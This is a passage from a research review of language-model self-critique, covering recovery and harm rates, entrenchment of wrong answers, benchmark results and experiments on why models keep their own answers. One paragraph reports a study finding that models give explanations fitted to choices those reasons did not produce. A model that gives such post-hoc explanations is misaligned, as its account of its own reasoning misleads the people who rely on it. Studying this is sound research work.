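A hundred identical answers that became more entrenched with each round could produce the same recovery rates. Fresh attempts would distinguish the two cases if a fresh attempt is as likely to succeed as the first revision was on the same question. In the mixed group, fresh attempts at the 68 remaining questions would get about 7 right, the same as revision. If the answers had become entrenched, fresh attempts would still succeed 20% of the time and get about 14 right. A constant recovery rate doesn't rule out entrenchment, since fresh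 attempts might succeed more often than revisions.

Real questions can differ as much as those in the example. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied the two-rate model to individual questions. They ran a small reasoning model through 80 rounds of verification and revision on nine competition maths problems that it usually got wrong, repeating the process 64 times per problem. On one geometry problem, accuracy rose from 18% in single attempts to 80% over the last ten rounds. It rose from 7.5% to 20% on a problem about dividing a disk and stayed at zero on one about intersecting graphs. The model failed a problem about a pentagon in all 128 single attempts, but 25% of its answers in the last ten rounds were right. Revision can therefore reach answers that fresh attempts rarely or never reach, although 80 rounds use far more computation than one attempt.

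Studies of persistent errors often can't separate the effect of a hard question from the effect of entrenchment. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) sampled models' answers at checkpoints during their reasoning, then let the reasoning continue for a short stretch. For the model Qwen3, wrong answers that matched all of the last few checkpoints were corrected in 10.3% of continuations, compared with 31.3% for those that matched fewer than half. The paper reports only this association, so repeating an answer may have made it harder to change, or hard questions may produce wrong answers that are both stable and difficult to fix.

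In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) had five models repair faulty Python programs in up to five passes, showing them a failing test each time. Most of the successful repairs came in the first two passes. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that the remaining problems "are not harder" and that the models' own reasoning had become the obstacle. That may be true, but the drop in successful repairs can't establish it, because a mixture of easy and hard problems would produce the same pattern.

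### Loops with a history or a stopping rule

The multi-round model assumes that the loop passes on only the last answer and that the rates stay constant. The first assumption held in Yang and colleagues' experiments because they showed the language model nothing else. They also found that the rates stayed nearly constant for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

Madaan and colleagues' loop breaks the first assumption because it keeps every earlier draft and critique in the prompt. In the shirt problem, a model may be less likely to change the answer 96 when the prompt also includes two favourable reviews of it. The recovery rate would then depend on the history and could change from round to round.

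Even without a history, the "wrong" category includes some answers that are easier to abandon than others. A critic should find it easier to reject an original price of 64 than one of 96 when the sale price is 80, because 64 is below the sale price. The average recovery rate therefore depends on which wrong answers the model is currently giving.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested directly whether history matters. Models revised texts to meet exact requirements, such as a word count, while a program gave them perfectly accurate external feedback by reporting every remaining violation. Loops in which the model repeated its earlier drafts were much less likely to succeed later, but Jiang and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that repetition causes failure.

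They therefore took loops that had started repeating and continued each one twice from the same draft and report, once with the earlier dialogue and once without it. If only the last draft and its report mattered, the two continuations should have done equally well. Removing the dialogue made the next revision more likely to break out of the repetition, by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. The final success rate rose much less, by 10.8 and 5.0 points, and most loops still failed. The earlier dialogue was keeping these models repeating themselves, but it was not the main reason they couldn't finish the task.

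Keeping the history can also help. Across other models and tasks, removing it changed the chance of breaking out by between −61 and +36 points. *A-ProS* (2026) describes a programming system that submits its code to an automatic judge and revises it up to three times. One version solved 40.4% of problems with the conversation history and 29.8% without it, and the history also reduced repeated failures. A record of failed attempts seems useful when an outside judge has marked them as failures, but an intrinsic loop has only the model's own assessment of its earlier drafts.

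A stopping rule also changes the model, because it can end revision while the answer is still wrong. Liu and colleagues analysed the rule in the Olympiad pipeline mentioned earlier, which accepts a solution after it passes five checks in a row. Suppose a wrong solution has an 80% chance of passing each check, and each revision has a 20% chance of correcting it. In each cycle, the solution then has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of being accepted and about a 13% chance (0.67 × 0.20) of failing a check and being corrected. Acceptance is more than twice as likely as correction, so about 71% of wrong solutions are eventually accepted without ever having been right.

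This is the closest equivalent to premature closure in these probability models. In practice, Liu and colleagues found that a different rule, which stops the process after ten failed checks in a row, did more damage. The small reasoning model solved two of the nine hard problems with both rules in place, while a majority vote over its 64 runs without them solved five.

### The spectral model of the blind spot

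The models so far take the recovery rate as given and don't explain why a language model would overlook its own error. Experiments have found that language models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the same error when it comes from someone else. In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer an explanation for this blind spot.

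Petrova and Vejsiu treat the model's internal state as a long list of numbers that changes with every word it writes. An error shifts this state slightly. A matrix for each step describes how a small shift before the step affects the state after it, and multiplying the matrices gives the effect over a whole stretch of text. The important quantity is the product's spectral radius, ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue. When the product is applied repeatedly, each application multiplies the shift by roughly ρ. At ρ = 1.1, ten applications multiply a shift by about 2.6, while at ρ = 0.9 they reduce it to about a third.

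Their main claim is that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1. An error the model makes itself then grows until the model's later predictions agree with it, leaving no mismatch to detect. When ρ is below 1, the error's effect fades and the model can detect that something was wrong. They argue that an error from outside the model does not grow this way because it enters as text.

That last step is hard to accept because a language model also processes its own earlier words as text, and the same words in the same place produce the same internal states no matter who wrote them. So if an error grows in one case, it should grow in the other. Labels that mark text as the user's or the model's could make a difference, but the argument doesn't rely on them.

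Their second claim concerns correction markers, words such as "Wait" that prompt a model to reconsider. A marker also shifts the internal state. Its sensitivity, κ, is the size of that shift divided by the combined size of the shift and the state. According to the theory, the marker triggers correction only if

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The proof has a gap here. Its calculation requires the marker to keep the spectral radius below 1, which gives the opposite condition, that κ must be *less* than this threshold. Petrova and Vejsiu then reverse the inequality with only a brief verbal argument.

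Even as stated, the threshold doesn't fit the blind spot. When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any marker should work. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous in that range and say training must first lower ρ. They explain the success of "Wait" by comparing its sensitivity, about 0.24, with a threshold of 0.026 at ρ = 0.95. But by their first claim, there is no blind spot at ρ = 0.95 for "Wait" to remove.

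The theory predicts a blind spot in models trained only on error-free example answers, and little or none in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Petrova and Vejsiu estimated ρ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two models of the first kind and measured blind-spot rates of 64.2% and 61.5%. For two models trained by reinforcement learning, ρ was 0.81 and 0.74, and the rates were 9.8% and 7.4%. These results match the prediction, but the difference in training could explain them without ρ. A better test would compare models trained the same way whose values of ρ fall on opposite sides of 1.

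## Benchmark studies: accuracy before and after self-critique

The simplest way to test a self-critique loop is to score a model's answers to a set of questions, have the model criticise and revise them, and score the revised answers. Researchers have run this test on many models since 2023. Accuracy rises in some studies and falls in others, sometimes for the same model on different tasks.

### The early dispute

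In 2023, Madaan and colleagues reported large gains from self-critique on tasks that included dialogue, computer code and maths. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the average gain at 20%, with only modest gains on maths. Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that revision sometimes made their results worse.

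Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the research up to May 2024 and attributed much of the conflict between studies to how the tests were designed. Some successful self-critique loops had used the correct answers for more than deciding when to stop. Reflexion, for example, told the model whether its answer matched the correct one.

Other studies started from needlessly poor first answers. In some of Madaan and colleagues' tasks, the drafting prompt contained faulty instructions or examples with the wrong labels, while the revision prompt had suitable ones. In studies of harmful text, researchers often didn't ask the model to avoid harmful content until the revision step. A better first prompt might have achieved much of the improvement without revision.

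Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown a model correcting its best first answers on general tasks through prompting alone. They made an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name separately. They also expected self-critique to work on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from four given numbers, because checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic.

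Wan and colleagues' tests on newer models only partly support that expectation. They ran one round of Madaan and colleagues' loop on five puzzle and maths tasks, including the Game of 24. On that puzzle, accuracy rose from 17% to 34% for GPT-4o but fell from 85% to 52% for DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over all five tasks, accuracy rose from 34% to 36% for GPT-4o and fell for the other three large models (from 30% to 25% for GPT-4o-mini, 73% to 70% for o3-mini and 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1). Evidently, having answers that are easy to check doesn't help much unless the critique prompt gets the model to do the check and act on the result.

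### Twenty-nine models on three tasks

Zhang ran the broadest of these comparisons, with 29 open-weight models. The models answered reading questions from BoolQ and grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, and on Corr2Cause they judged whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. Not every model has a result on every task, which leaves 82 combinations of model and task.

| Task | Accuracy fell | Unchanged | Accuracy rose |
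|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| Corr2Cause | 9 | 3 | 14 |

Of the 20 losses on BoolQ, 12 were under one percentage point. The largest was for Devstral-2, a coding model, which fell from 91% to 30%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. Bad reasoning alone is unlikely to push accuracy that low. Zhang scored missing or unreadable final answers as wrong, so a formatting problem may be responsible.

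For six combinations, Zhang gives the counts behind the recovery and harm rates:

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
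| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 |

The two Llama rows show the effect of starting accuracy described earlier. On BoolQ, Olmo corrected a much smaller share of its errors than the larger Llama model but did better overall because it changed so few right answers to wrong ones. At Olmo's rates, revision would leave accuracy unchanged at a starting accuracy of about 94%, compared with about 87% for the Llama model.

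The effect of self-critique also depends on the task, even when starting accuracy is about the same. Zhang tested five smaller models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. After revision, all five were more accurate on GSM8K and less accurate on BoolQ. One started at 87.2% on GSM8K and gained 3.1 points, but started at 88.9% on BoolQ and lost 0.8. Perhaps a model reviewing arithmetic has something definite to recheck, while one rereading a passage mostly second-guesses its answer.

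A second pass may help some reasoning models simply by giving them more room to work. Zhang limited how much these models could write before answering, and in one GSM8K run about half of the first attempts reached the limit.

The largest gain on GSM8K is also somewhat suspect. Llama-3.1-8B initially solved only 17.4% of these grade-school problems, and Zhang doesn't explain why. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on MATH500, a set of much harder competition problems, and it got 46.4% right on its first attempt. Zhang's first answers were therefore probably far from the model's best, and some of the 25.5-point gain may be the kind that Kamoi and colleagues warned about.

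On Corr2Cause, three different models scored exactly 84.77% before self-critique. That would happen if each gave the same answer to every question and that answer was right 84.77% of the time. If so, a model could gain a lot on this task just by giving the common answer more often, which makes one model's rise from 56.1% to 83.7% a little less impressive.

### How to ask, and when

Zhang also tested the effect of the revision prompt's wording. Eleven models revised the same first answers to BoolQ questions under five prompts, which ranged from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to switch. Average accuracy fell under all five. It fell least with a neutral prompt, which told the model to check its answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Stronger encouragement to switch added more harmful flips than recoveries, which is unsurprising because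 most models got over 80% of their first answers right and had few errors to fix.

Another way to avoid harm is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained a rule for choosing which first answers to revise, based on signals such as the model's confidence, the length of its response and whether the answer is in the required format. Training requires questions with known answers, but the rule can then be used on questions without them.

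This is harder than spotting wrong answers, because the rule has to predict how revision will change the answer. A model may be unsure of a wrong answer and still fail to fix it, in which case revision only wastes time.

Revising only when the rule recommended it sometimes worked much better than always revising. On BoolQ, always revising lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while following the rule raised it to 86.0%. The revisions made under the rule corrected 276 wrong answers and made 106 correct answers wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, accuracy was only 0.6 points higher with the rule than with always revising. The model whose accuracy on Corr2Cause rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it always revised stayed at 56.1% under the rule.

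Zhang then chose one policy for each model and task: never revise, always revise or follow the rule. In 10 of the 82 combinations, the chosen policy still did worse than leaving the first answers alone.

Zhang calls the results for the rule exploratory. For some of the older runs, it's unclear from the records whether the questions used to tune the rule were separate from those used to test it, so the rule may look better than it is. Zhang could recheck answers one by one for only two of the 82 combinations. The study also included none of the strongest commercial systems and no model with more than 123 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

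### Which errors yield

If the "deeper errors" hypothesis in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* is right, revision should fix calculation slips more often than misunderstandings of the problem.

The evidence comes from 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Three models answered them and then revised only their wrong answers.

| | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers | 168 | 148 | 30 |
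| Share that were calculation errors | 62% | 37% | 22% |
| Recovered in one revision | 45 (26.8%) | 43 (29.1%) | 5 (16.7%) |
| Recovered within three rounds | 114 (67.9%) | 90 (60.8%) | 6 (20.0%) |

DeepSeek was the most accurate model and had the lowest recovery rate, but it made only 30 errors. Three more recoveries would have matched its recovery rate after one revision to GPT-3.5's. DeepSeek's 95% confidence interval, 6% to 35%, contains all of GPT-3.5's, 20% to 34%.

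The three-round results are stronger evidence that DeepSeek's errors were unusually hard to correct. If every error had the same chance of being corrected in each round as in the single revision, three rounds would correct about 61% of GPT-3.5's errors, 64% of Claude's and 42% of DeepSeek's. The actual results were close to these figures for GPT-3.5 and Claude, but DeepSeek corrected only 20%, so most of its errors probably had little chance of being corrected in any round. This comparison is rough because the three-round test used a different procedure from the single revision.

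Persistent errors may not be misunderstandings, though. The paper doesn't test this directly, because it doesn't report recovery rates for each type of error. The results for the two weaker models are slight evidence against the hypothesis, since calculation errors made up a much smaller share of Claude's errors than of GPT-3.5's, yet Claude recovered a little more often.

The classification is also questionable. Each model labelled its own errors, and a model that misunderstood a problem may not recognise that it did. DeepSeek's reported shares (44%, 33% and 22%) also can't be based on all 30 of its errors, though they would fit a total of 9, 18 or 27.

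The experiment also measured error detection separately from repair. When asked whether their wrong solutions were correct, GPT-3.5 recognised 82% as wrong and Claude only 10%, yet Claude repaired slightly more. A model can evidently repair an answer by solving the problem again, without having identified a fault. The 82% may overstate GPT-3.5's ability to detect errors, because the test included no correct solutions and a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%.

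Models sometimes recovered from errors less often when they first identified a suspect step and then revised with that step as a hint. GPT-3.5's recovery rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%. A hint that points to the wrong step could keep a model within its original approach. DeepSeek's recoveries rose from five to eight, although the paper states that hints hurt every model.

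To address misunderstandings of the problem, Wan and colleagues had the model restate it in general terms before revising, listing its quantities, constraints and type. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy on the five tasks then rose from 30% to 54%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 69% to 72%, whereas ordinary self-critique had lowered both. But GPT-4o-mini also rose from 55% to 100% on sorting words, a task that leaves little to misunderstand, so the restatement probably gave it a better method as well. The models hadn't written such a restatement before their first answers, where it might have helped just as much.

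### Tasks with an easy check

Stav and colleagues studied the type of task rather than the type of error. They tested five models, and revision helped most clearly on SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies every clause of a long formula. Such a combination can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and harmful flips affected at most 2.1% of the puzzles for any model.

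The prompts may account for part of this. The revision prompt told the model to check the clauses one by one, while the first prompt only asked for values that satisfied all of them. Stav and colleagues made sure the revision prompt contained no new facts about the puzzle, but its advice on checking could have gone into the first prompt too.

They also had two strong models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate 23 kinds of reasoning task by how easy the answers are to check and how much reasoning the task needs. Both ratings correlated with the gain from self-critique (0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for amount of reasoning, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking). The largest gain, 16.2 points, came on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who owns what. The largest loss, 4.3 points, came on film recommendations, which received very low ratings on both measures. Starting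 accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain (0.05).

There were exceptions. Zebra puzzles rated only 36 out of 100 for ease of checking, and questions about geometric shapes lost 2.1 points even though they needed a great deal of reasoning. The ratings therefore show a tendency, and relying on them to decide on any one task would be risky.

Overall accuracy can also rise even when a model changes many right answers to wrong ones. Stav and colleagues gave the models 200 expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek V3.1 got 27 right at first. During revision, it changed 17 of those to wrong answers and corrected 30 of its 173 wrong answers, for a final score of 40. The gain of 6.5 points is significant on paper, but random guessing would also score 40 on average if every question had five options. The model also lost well over half of its original right answers,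 so it was not correcting itself in any useful sense.

### More rounds

In most of these studies, models revised each answer once. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) let six models revise each answer up to five times. They compared two formats for the same questions, one with free-form answers and one with a list of options. The questions came from two sets, one on ambiguous pronouns and one on common misconceptions.

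Free-form answers changed often. Many early changes corrected wrong answers, but changes from right to wrong became more common in later rounds as answers drifted away from the question. Multiple-choice answers changed much less, and both right and wrong choices usually stayed the same. Rahmani and colleagues attribute this to inertia, in which a model that has given the correct option a low probability needs a very persuasive argument to switch to it.

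The effect on accuracy was smaller than this contrast suggests. Averaged over the six models with the basic prompt, the results were:

| Questions and format | First answer | After five revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, free-form | 21.3% | 21.7% |
| Pronouns, multiple choice | 36.5% | 38.2% |
| Misconceptions, free-form | 73.3% | 72.6% |
| Misconceptions, multiple choice | 57.5% | 61.9% |

Accuracy on multiple choice was slightly better in the end, even though some wrong choices were never corrected. Judging by the scores, each set seems to have had only about 100 questions, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

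An answer that a model keeps defending through repeated self-critique may be correct even if the benchmark marks it wrong, as one of the printed examples shows. Llama-3.1-8B had to identify who "his", "he" and "him" referred to in a sentence about an engineer, a client and a payment policy. It switched to option D in the first revision and kept it for the remaining four, each time with a new argument. The multiple-choice answer key counts D as wrong because it attributes the policy to the engineer. The key for the free-form version of the same question attributes the policy to the client, so D seems to have been right by that key.

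Models do not always keep a wrong option. DeepSeek constantly changed its answers to Humanity's Last Exam, which were also multiple-choice. Rahmani and colleagues only asked models to review their previous responses, whereas Stav and colleagues used a separate critique from a "strict, skeptical" critic. The prompt may matter as much as the answer format.

Bilal and colleagues found larger gains from repeated revision. Their method makes eight attempts at a maths problem and puts each through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction. The most common of the eight final answers wins. On MATH500, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% with a vote over eight unrevised attempts and 58.0% with revision. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 49.8% to 56.2%, and a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths rose from 79.0% to 81.6%. The models continued to correct wrong answers in later rounds, and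 few winning answers changed from right to wrong.

Voting helps explain why the harmful flips did so little damage. Individual corrections were noisy, but if revision spoils one of five matching right answers, the other four can still win the vote. A loop that revises a single answer has no other answers to outvote a bad revision.

When Bilal and colleagues removed the critique step but kept the rewriting and correction, Qwen2.5-1.5B still scored 55.6% on MATH500. It kept about nine-tenths of the full method's gain over the plain vote.

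More rounds did not reliably improve scores either. On a smaller set of competition problems, with eight attempts, the same model scored 25.0% after two rounds, 27.5% after three, 32.5% after four and 27.5% after five. Ministral-8B did best after two rounds.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), which presents CorrectBench, a benchmark of common-sense, maths and coding questions, also reports diminishing returns from longer chains of correction. It nevertheless concludes that modern models are increasingly capable of genuine self-correction, and singles out DeepSeek-R1 for consistent improvement. That is hard to reconcile with the eight points DeepSeek-R1 lost in Wan and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different tasks and methods, and some of the methods in CorrectBench search the web, which gives them external feedback.

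### Medical exam questions

Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, tested repeated self-critique on questions closer to diagnosis. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reasoned step by step to an answer, then reviewed it as a "critical medical reasoning reviewer" until they accepted the answer or reached ten rounds. The questions came from MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams; HeadQA, which draws on Spanish specialist exams; and PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of research abstracts.

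| Questions | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (1,273) | 87.8% | 88.8% | 74.8% | 76.0% |
| HeadQA (244) | 91.4% | 90.6% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| PubMedQA (500) | 70.8% | 69.0% | 71.6% | 69.6% |

These changes are small. GPT-4o answered two fewer questions correctly on HeadQA and nine fewer on PubMedQA. Accuracy usually settled within a few rounds, and further rounds did not steadily improve it.

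The stopping rule explains why so little changed. GPT-4o accepted its first answer without revision on more than 85% of the questions in each set. On PubMedQA, 29% of its first answers were wrong, so even if every answer it reopened was wrong, it must have approved wrong answers to at least 14% of all the questions at the first review, which is nearly half of its errors.

Zhan and colleagues conjecture that GPT-4o rationalises its first interpretation in later reviews, in a way that resembles confirmation bias. In a doctor, sticking to a first interpretation like this might well be called premature closure. But their data fit a simpler explanation equally well. If GPT-4o misread an abstract because it lacked the relevant knowledge, it would probably misread it again even without seeing its earlier answer.

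### The missing fresh attempt

The wrong options that persisted in Rahmani and colleagues' tests are ambiguous in the same way. Without fresh attempts at the same questions, a before-and-after comparison can't show whether those answers were entrenched.

Recoveries and harmful flips are ambiguous too, because models often answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a benchmark has 50 questions that a model gets right 90% of the time and 50 that it gets right 10% of the time. On average, it gets 50 right. If it answers everything again without seeing its earlier answers, it will turn about 9 right answers into wrong ones and 9 wrong answers into right ones. A before-and-after study would report recovery and harm rates of 18% each, although no critique had taken place.

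Stav and colleagues reduced this random variation by having the models always choose the most probable next word. But the revision prompt differs from the first prompt, so it could still change the answer by itself, even without a draft to revise.

Kamoi and colleagues recommend comparing self-critique with a vote among several separate attempts that uses a similar amount of computation. Bilal and colleagues come closest to this, but they matched the number of attempts, not the computation. Eight attempts, each followed by four rounds of three steps, require 104 calls to the model, compared with 8 for the plain vote. They argue that extra attempts would mostly repeat the same few lines of reasoning and show that variety grows slowly up to 32 attempts, but they did not run a vote among 100 attempts.

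Comparing self-critique with a majority vote over independent answers, using equal computation, would show whether revision is a good use of that computation, but not whether seeing its first answer makes a model less likely to reach the correct one.

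## Experiments on why a model keeps its own wrong answer

Researchers can test whether giving an answer makes a model less likely to abandon it by controlling what the model sees before it decides again. They can hide its first answer, say that another model wrote it, or put the same words in a different part of the conversation.

### Hiding the first answer

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on city latitudes, the main model, Google's open-weight Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 two-option questions. A second prompt either showed or hid the model's first answer, gave advice from a fictitious second language model, and let the model change its answer. The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, and its answer either opposed the model's, agreed with it or was blank.

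Overall, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see it and 32.5% when it could not. These averages combine very different results for the three kinds of advice:

| Advice | Changed a visible answer | Changed a hidden answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Blank | 0% | about 12% (implied by the averages) |
| Agreeing | 0% | almost 0% |

The cases with blank advice are the closest to an intrinsic loop, because the model receives no new information. Gemma never changed a visible answer in these cases. About a quarter of its first answers were wrong, and it corrected none of them, a recovery rate of zero.

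Gemma would probably have corrected some of its wrong answers if they had been hidden from it. With two options, any change to a wrong answer corrects it, and Gemma was more likely to change low-confidence answers, which were also more often wrong. Keeping those wrong answers when they were visible comes close to meeting the definition of entrenchment. Showing Gemma its answers may not have lowered its accuracy, though, because hiding them also led it to abandon right ones.

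Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence without asking the model about it. Before writing each word, a language model computes a score for every possible next word. They compared the scores for "a" and "b" just after the words "My answer is:". With two options, confidence in the chosen one is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ))

where d is the chosen option's lead over the other and τ is a scaling constant. With τ set to 1, a lead of 3.3 would mean 96% confidence, which is too high for this model. The researchers set τ to 3.3, the value that best matched confidence to accuracy on 40,000 other questions, and the same lead then means 73%.

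Reading the scores adds nothing to the prompt, so the model can decide again with no record of its earlier answer or confidence. When the model could see its earlier answer, its confidence in that answer rose by an average of 21 percentage points, after adjusting for the advice. When the answer was hidden and the advice was blank, its average confidence stayed almost exactly where it should have been. The model apparently treated its own answer as extra evidence that the answer was right.

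### Copying, or consistency?

A model might keep a visible answer by copying it without rereading the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own right answers, so it was not copying blindly. Copying could still play a part on questions where a model is unsure, as Gemma often was about latitudes.

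Another possibility is that models give more weight to information in the prompt than to what they learned in training. The researchers tested this by inventing cities and listing their latitudes in the prompt, so that it contained both the answer and the evidence. Gemma still changed fewer visible answers (17.2%) than hidden ones (33.2%).

The difference between visible and hidden answers disappeared when the prompt said that a different model had given the first answer. Gemma changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models have a drive to be consistent with their own choices. The prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have given Gemma a separate reason to discount that model's answer.

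Models other than Gemma 3 12B also tended to keep a visible answer. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed 18.1% of visible answers and 42.6% of hidden ones. The gap between these two rates was 16.7 percentage points for a larger Gemma model and 15.3 for GPT-4o.

Two other studies found that earlier answers influence later ones even when no error is involved. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a model made an arbitrary choice among ten numbered options, and the researchers put that choice into the conversation. Its later preference matched the choice in about 99% of cases. Its explanations also fitted whichever option it had picked, so a model can give reasons for an answer that played no part in producing it.

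Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, found that a model's answer to one question can also shift its answer to a different one. Armstrong fixed a model's reply to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" at yes or no, then measured how this changed its answer to another question about chess. The conversation included no request for consistency. In each of 22 open-weight models, removing a single pattern from the model's internal activity eliminated at least 83% of the effect. The questions were mostly matters of opinion, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing the pattern would help a model correct a mistake.

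### Stubborn and easily swayed

Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to opposing advice. When its answer was hidden, Gemma adjusted its confidence after opposing advice 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, but only 1.1 times as much after agreeing advice.

The clearest case is an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50%, which is no better than a coin toss on a question with two options. Gemma should have ignored its advice, but it usually switched its answer unless its confidence was above 77%. When the adviser's accuracy was 70%, a perfect reasoner would have kept any answer held with more than 70% confidence, but Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above 96%.

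GPT-4o tended both to keep its answer when nothing challenged it and to change it when advised otherwise. When it could see its answer, it changed that answer in 0.7% of cases with blank advice and 83.8% of cases with opposing advice.

A self-critique loop could therefore fail in two ways. In the shirt problem, a critique that finds no fault would leave the wrong answer, 96, in place, while a mistaken objection could make the model abandon the right answer, 100. Suppose the model is 90% sure of 100, and a critic that is right 70% of the time objects. The odds in favour of 100 fall from 9:1 to 27:7, a probability of about 79%, so the model should keep its answer. But at 90% confidence, Gemma would usually have switched if its answer was hidden. This tendency to switch may be why Yang and colleagues found that asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy.

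A model might not react this way to its own critique. The opposing advice in these experiments supposedly came from another model, and a critique the model wrote itself might influence it less. Gemma and GPT-4o also answered with a single letter and wrote no critique.

### The same error in someone else's message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured the blind spot that Petrova and Vejsiu try to explain with their spectral model. Tsui tested each error in two versions. In one, the error was in the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model could continue from there. In the other, the error was in the user's message, and the model wrote a new reply.

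Tsui calculated the size of the blind spot as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty steps in competition maths. These are the average accuracies of 14 models that had not been trained to reason at length before answering:

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
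|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial (286) | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school maths (1,313) | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths (448) | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

On grade-school maths, the models corrected only about a fifth as many errors in their own replies as in the user's message, a blind spot of roughly 79%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across models and question sets. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models could evidently correct most of these errors.

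The models may have had no reason to keep writing. A user who states a wrong answer is waiting for a response, whereas a model that has just given a final answer has finished its task. In Tsui's printed example, the model stops right after its answer. Appending "Wait" makes it awkward to stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the error's position in the conversation changes along with the role, and doesn't claim that authorship is responsible. A self-critique loop explicitly asks for a review, so the blind spot might be much smaller there.

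Planted errors also differ from the ones models make themselves. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and test set. Many of the rest may have been too hard for the models to correct. Some of the corrections could also be chance, since there were no fresh attempts for comparison.

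Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example conversations, at least half the examples contain no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections cut its blind spot by 76%.

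The blind spot is a ratio, so it could also shrink because a model got worse at correcting the user's errors. On grade-school maths, Llama's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message, but rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own reply. Most of the reduction in the blind spot therefore came from the model getting better at correcting its own errors.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which also fits this explanation. Tsui did find blind spots of 52.5% in Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4, both commercial models.

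### Flagging an error and getting the answer right

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) came closer to a self-critique loop by asking the model to audit its reasoning. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, among the model's recorded thoughts. In some versions they also repeated the claim, word for word, in a user's message, in a calculator's output or in a block labelled as memory.

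They tested 12 combinations of model and task with 30 items each. In 10 of them, repeating the claim in at least one of these other places significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected it, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. The effect on final answers was much less impressive, as the results for two models on maths problems show:

| Model and location of the claim | Explicitly rejected the claim | Correct final answer |
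|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, thoughts only | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, thoughts and memory | 70.0% | 80.0% |
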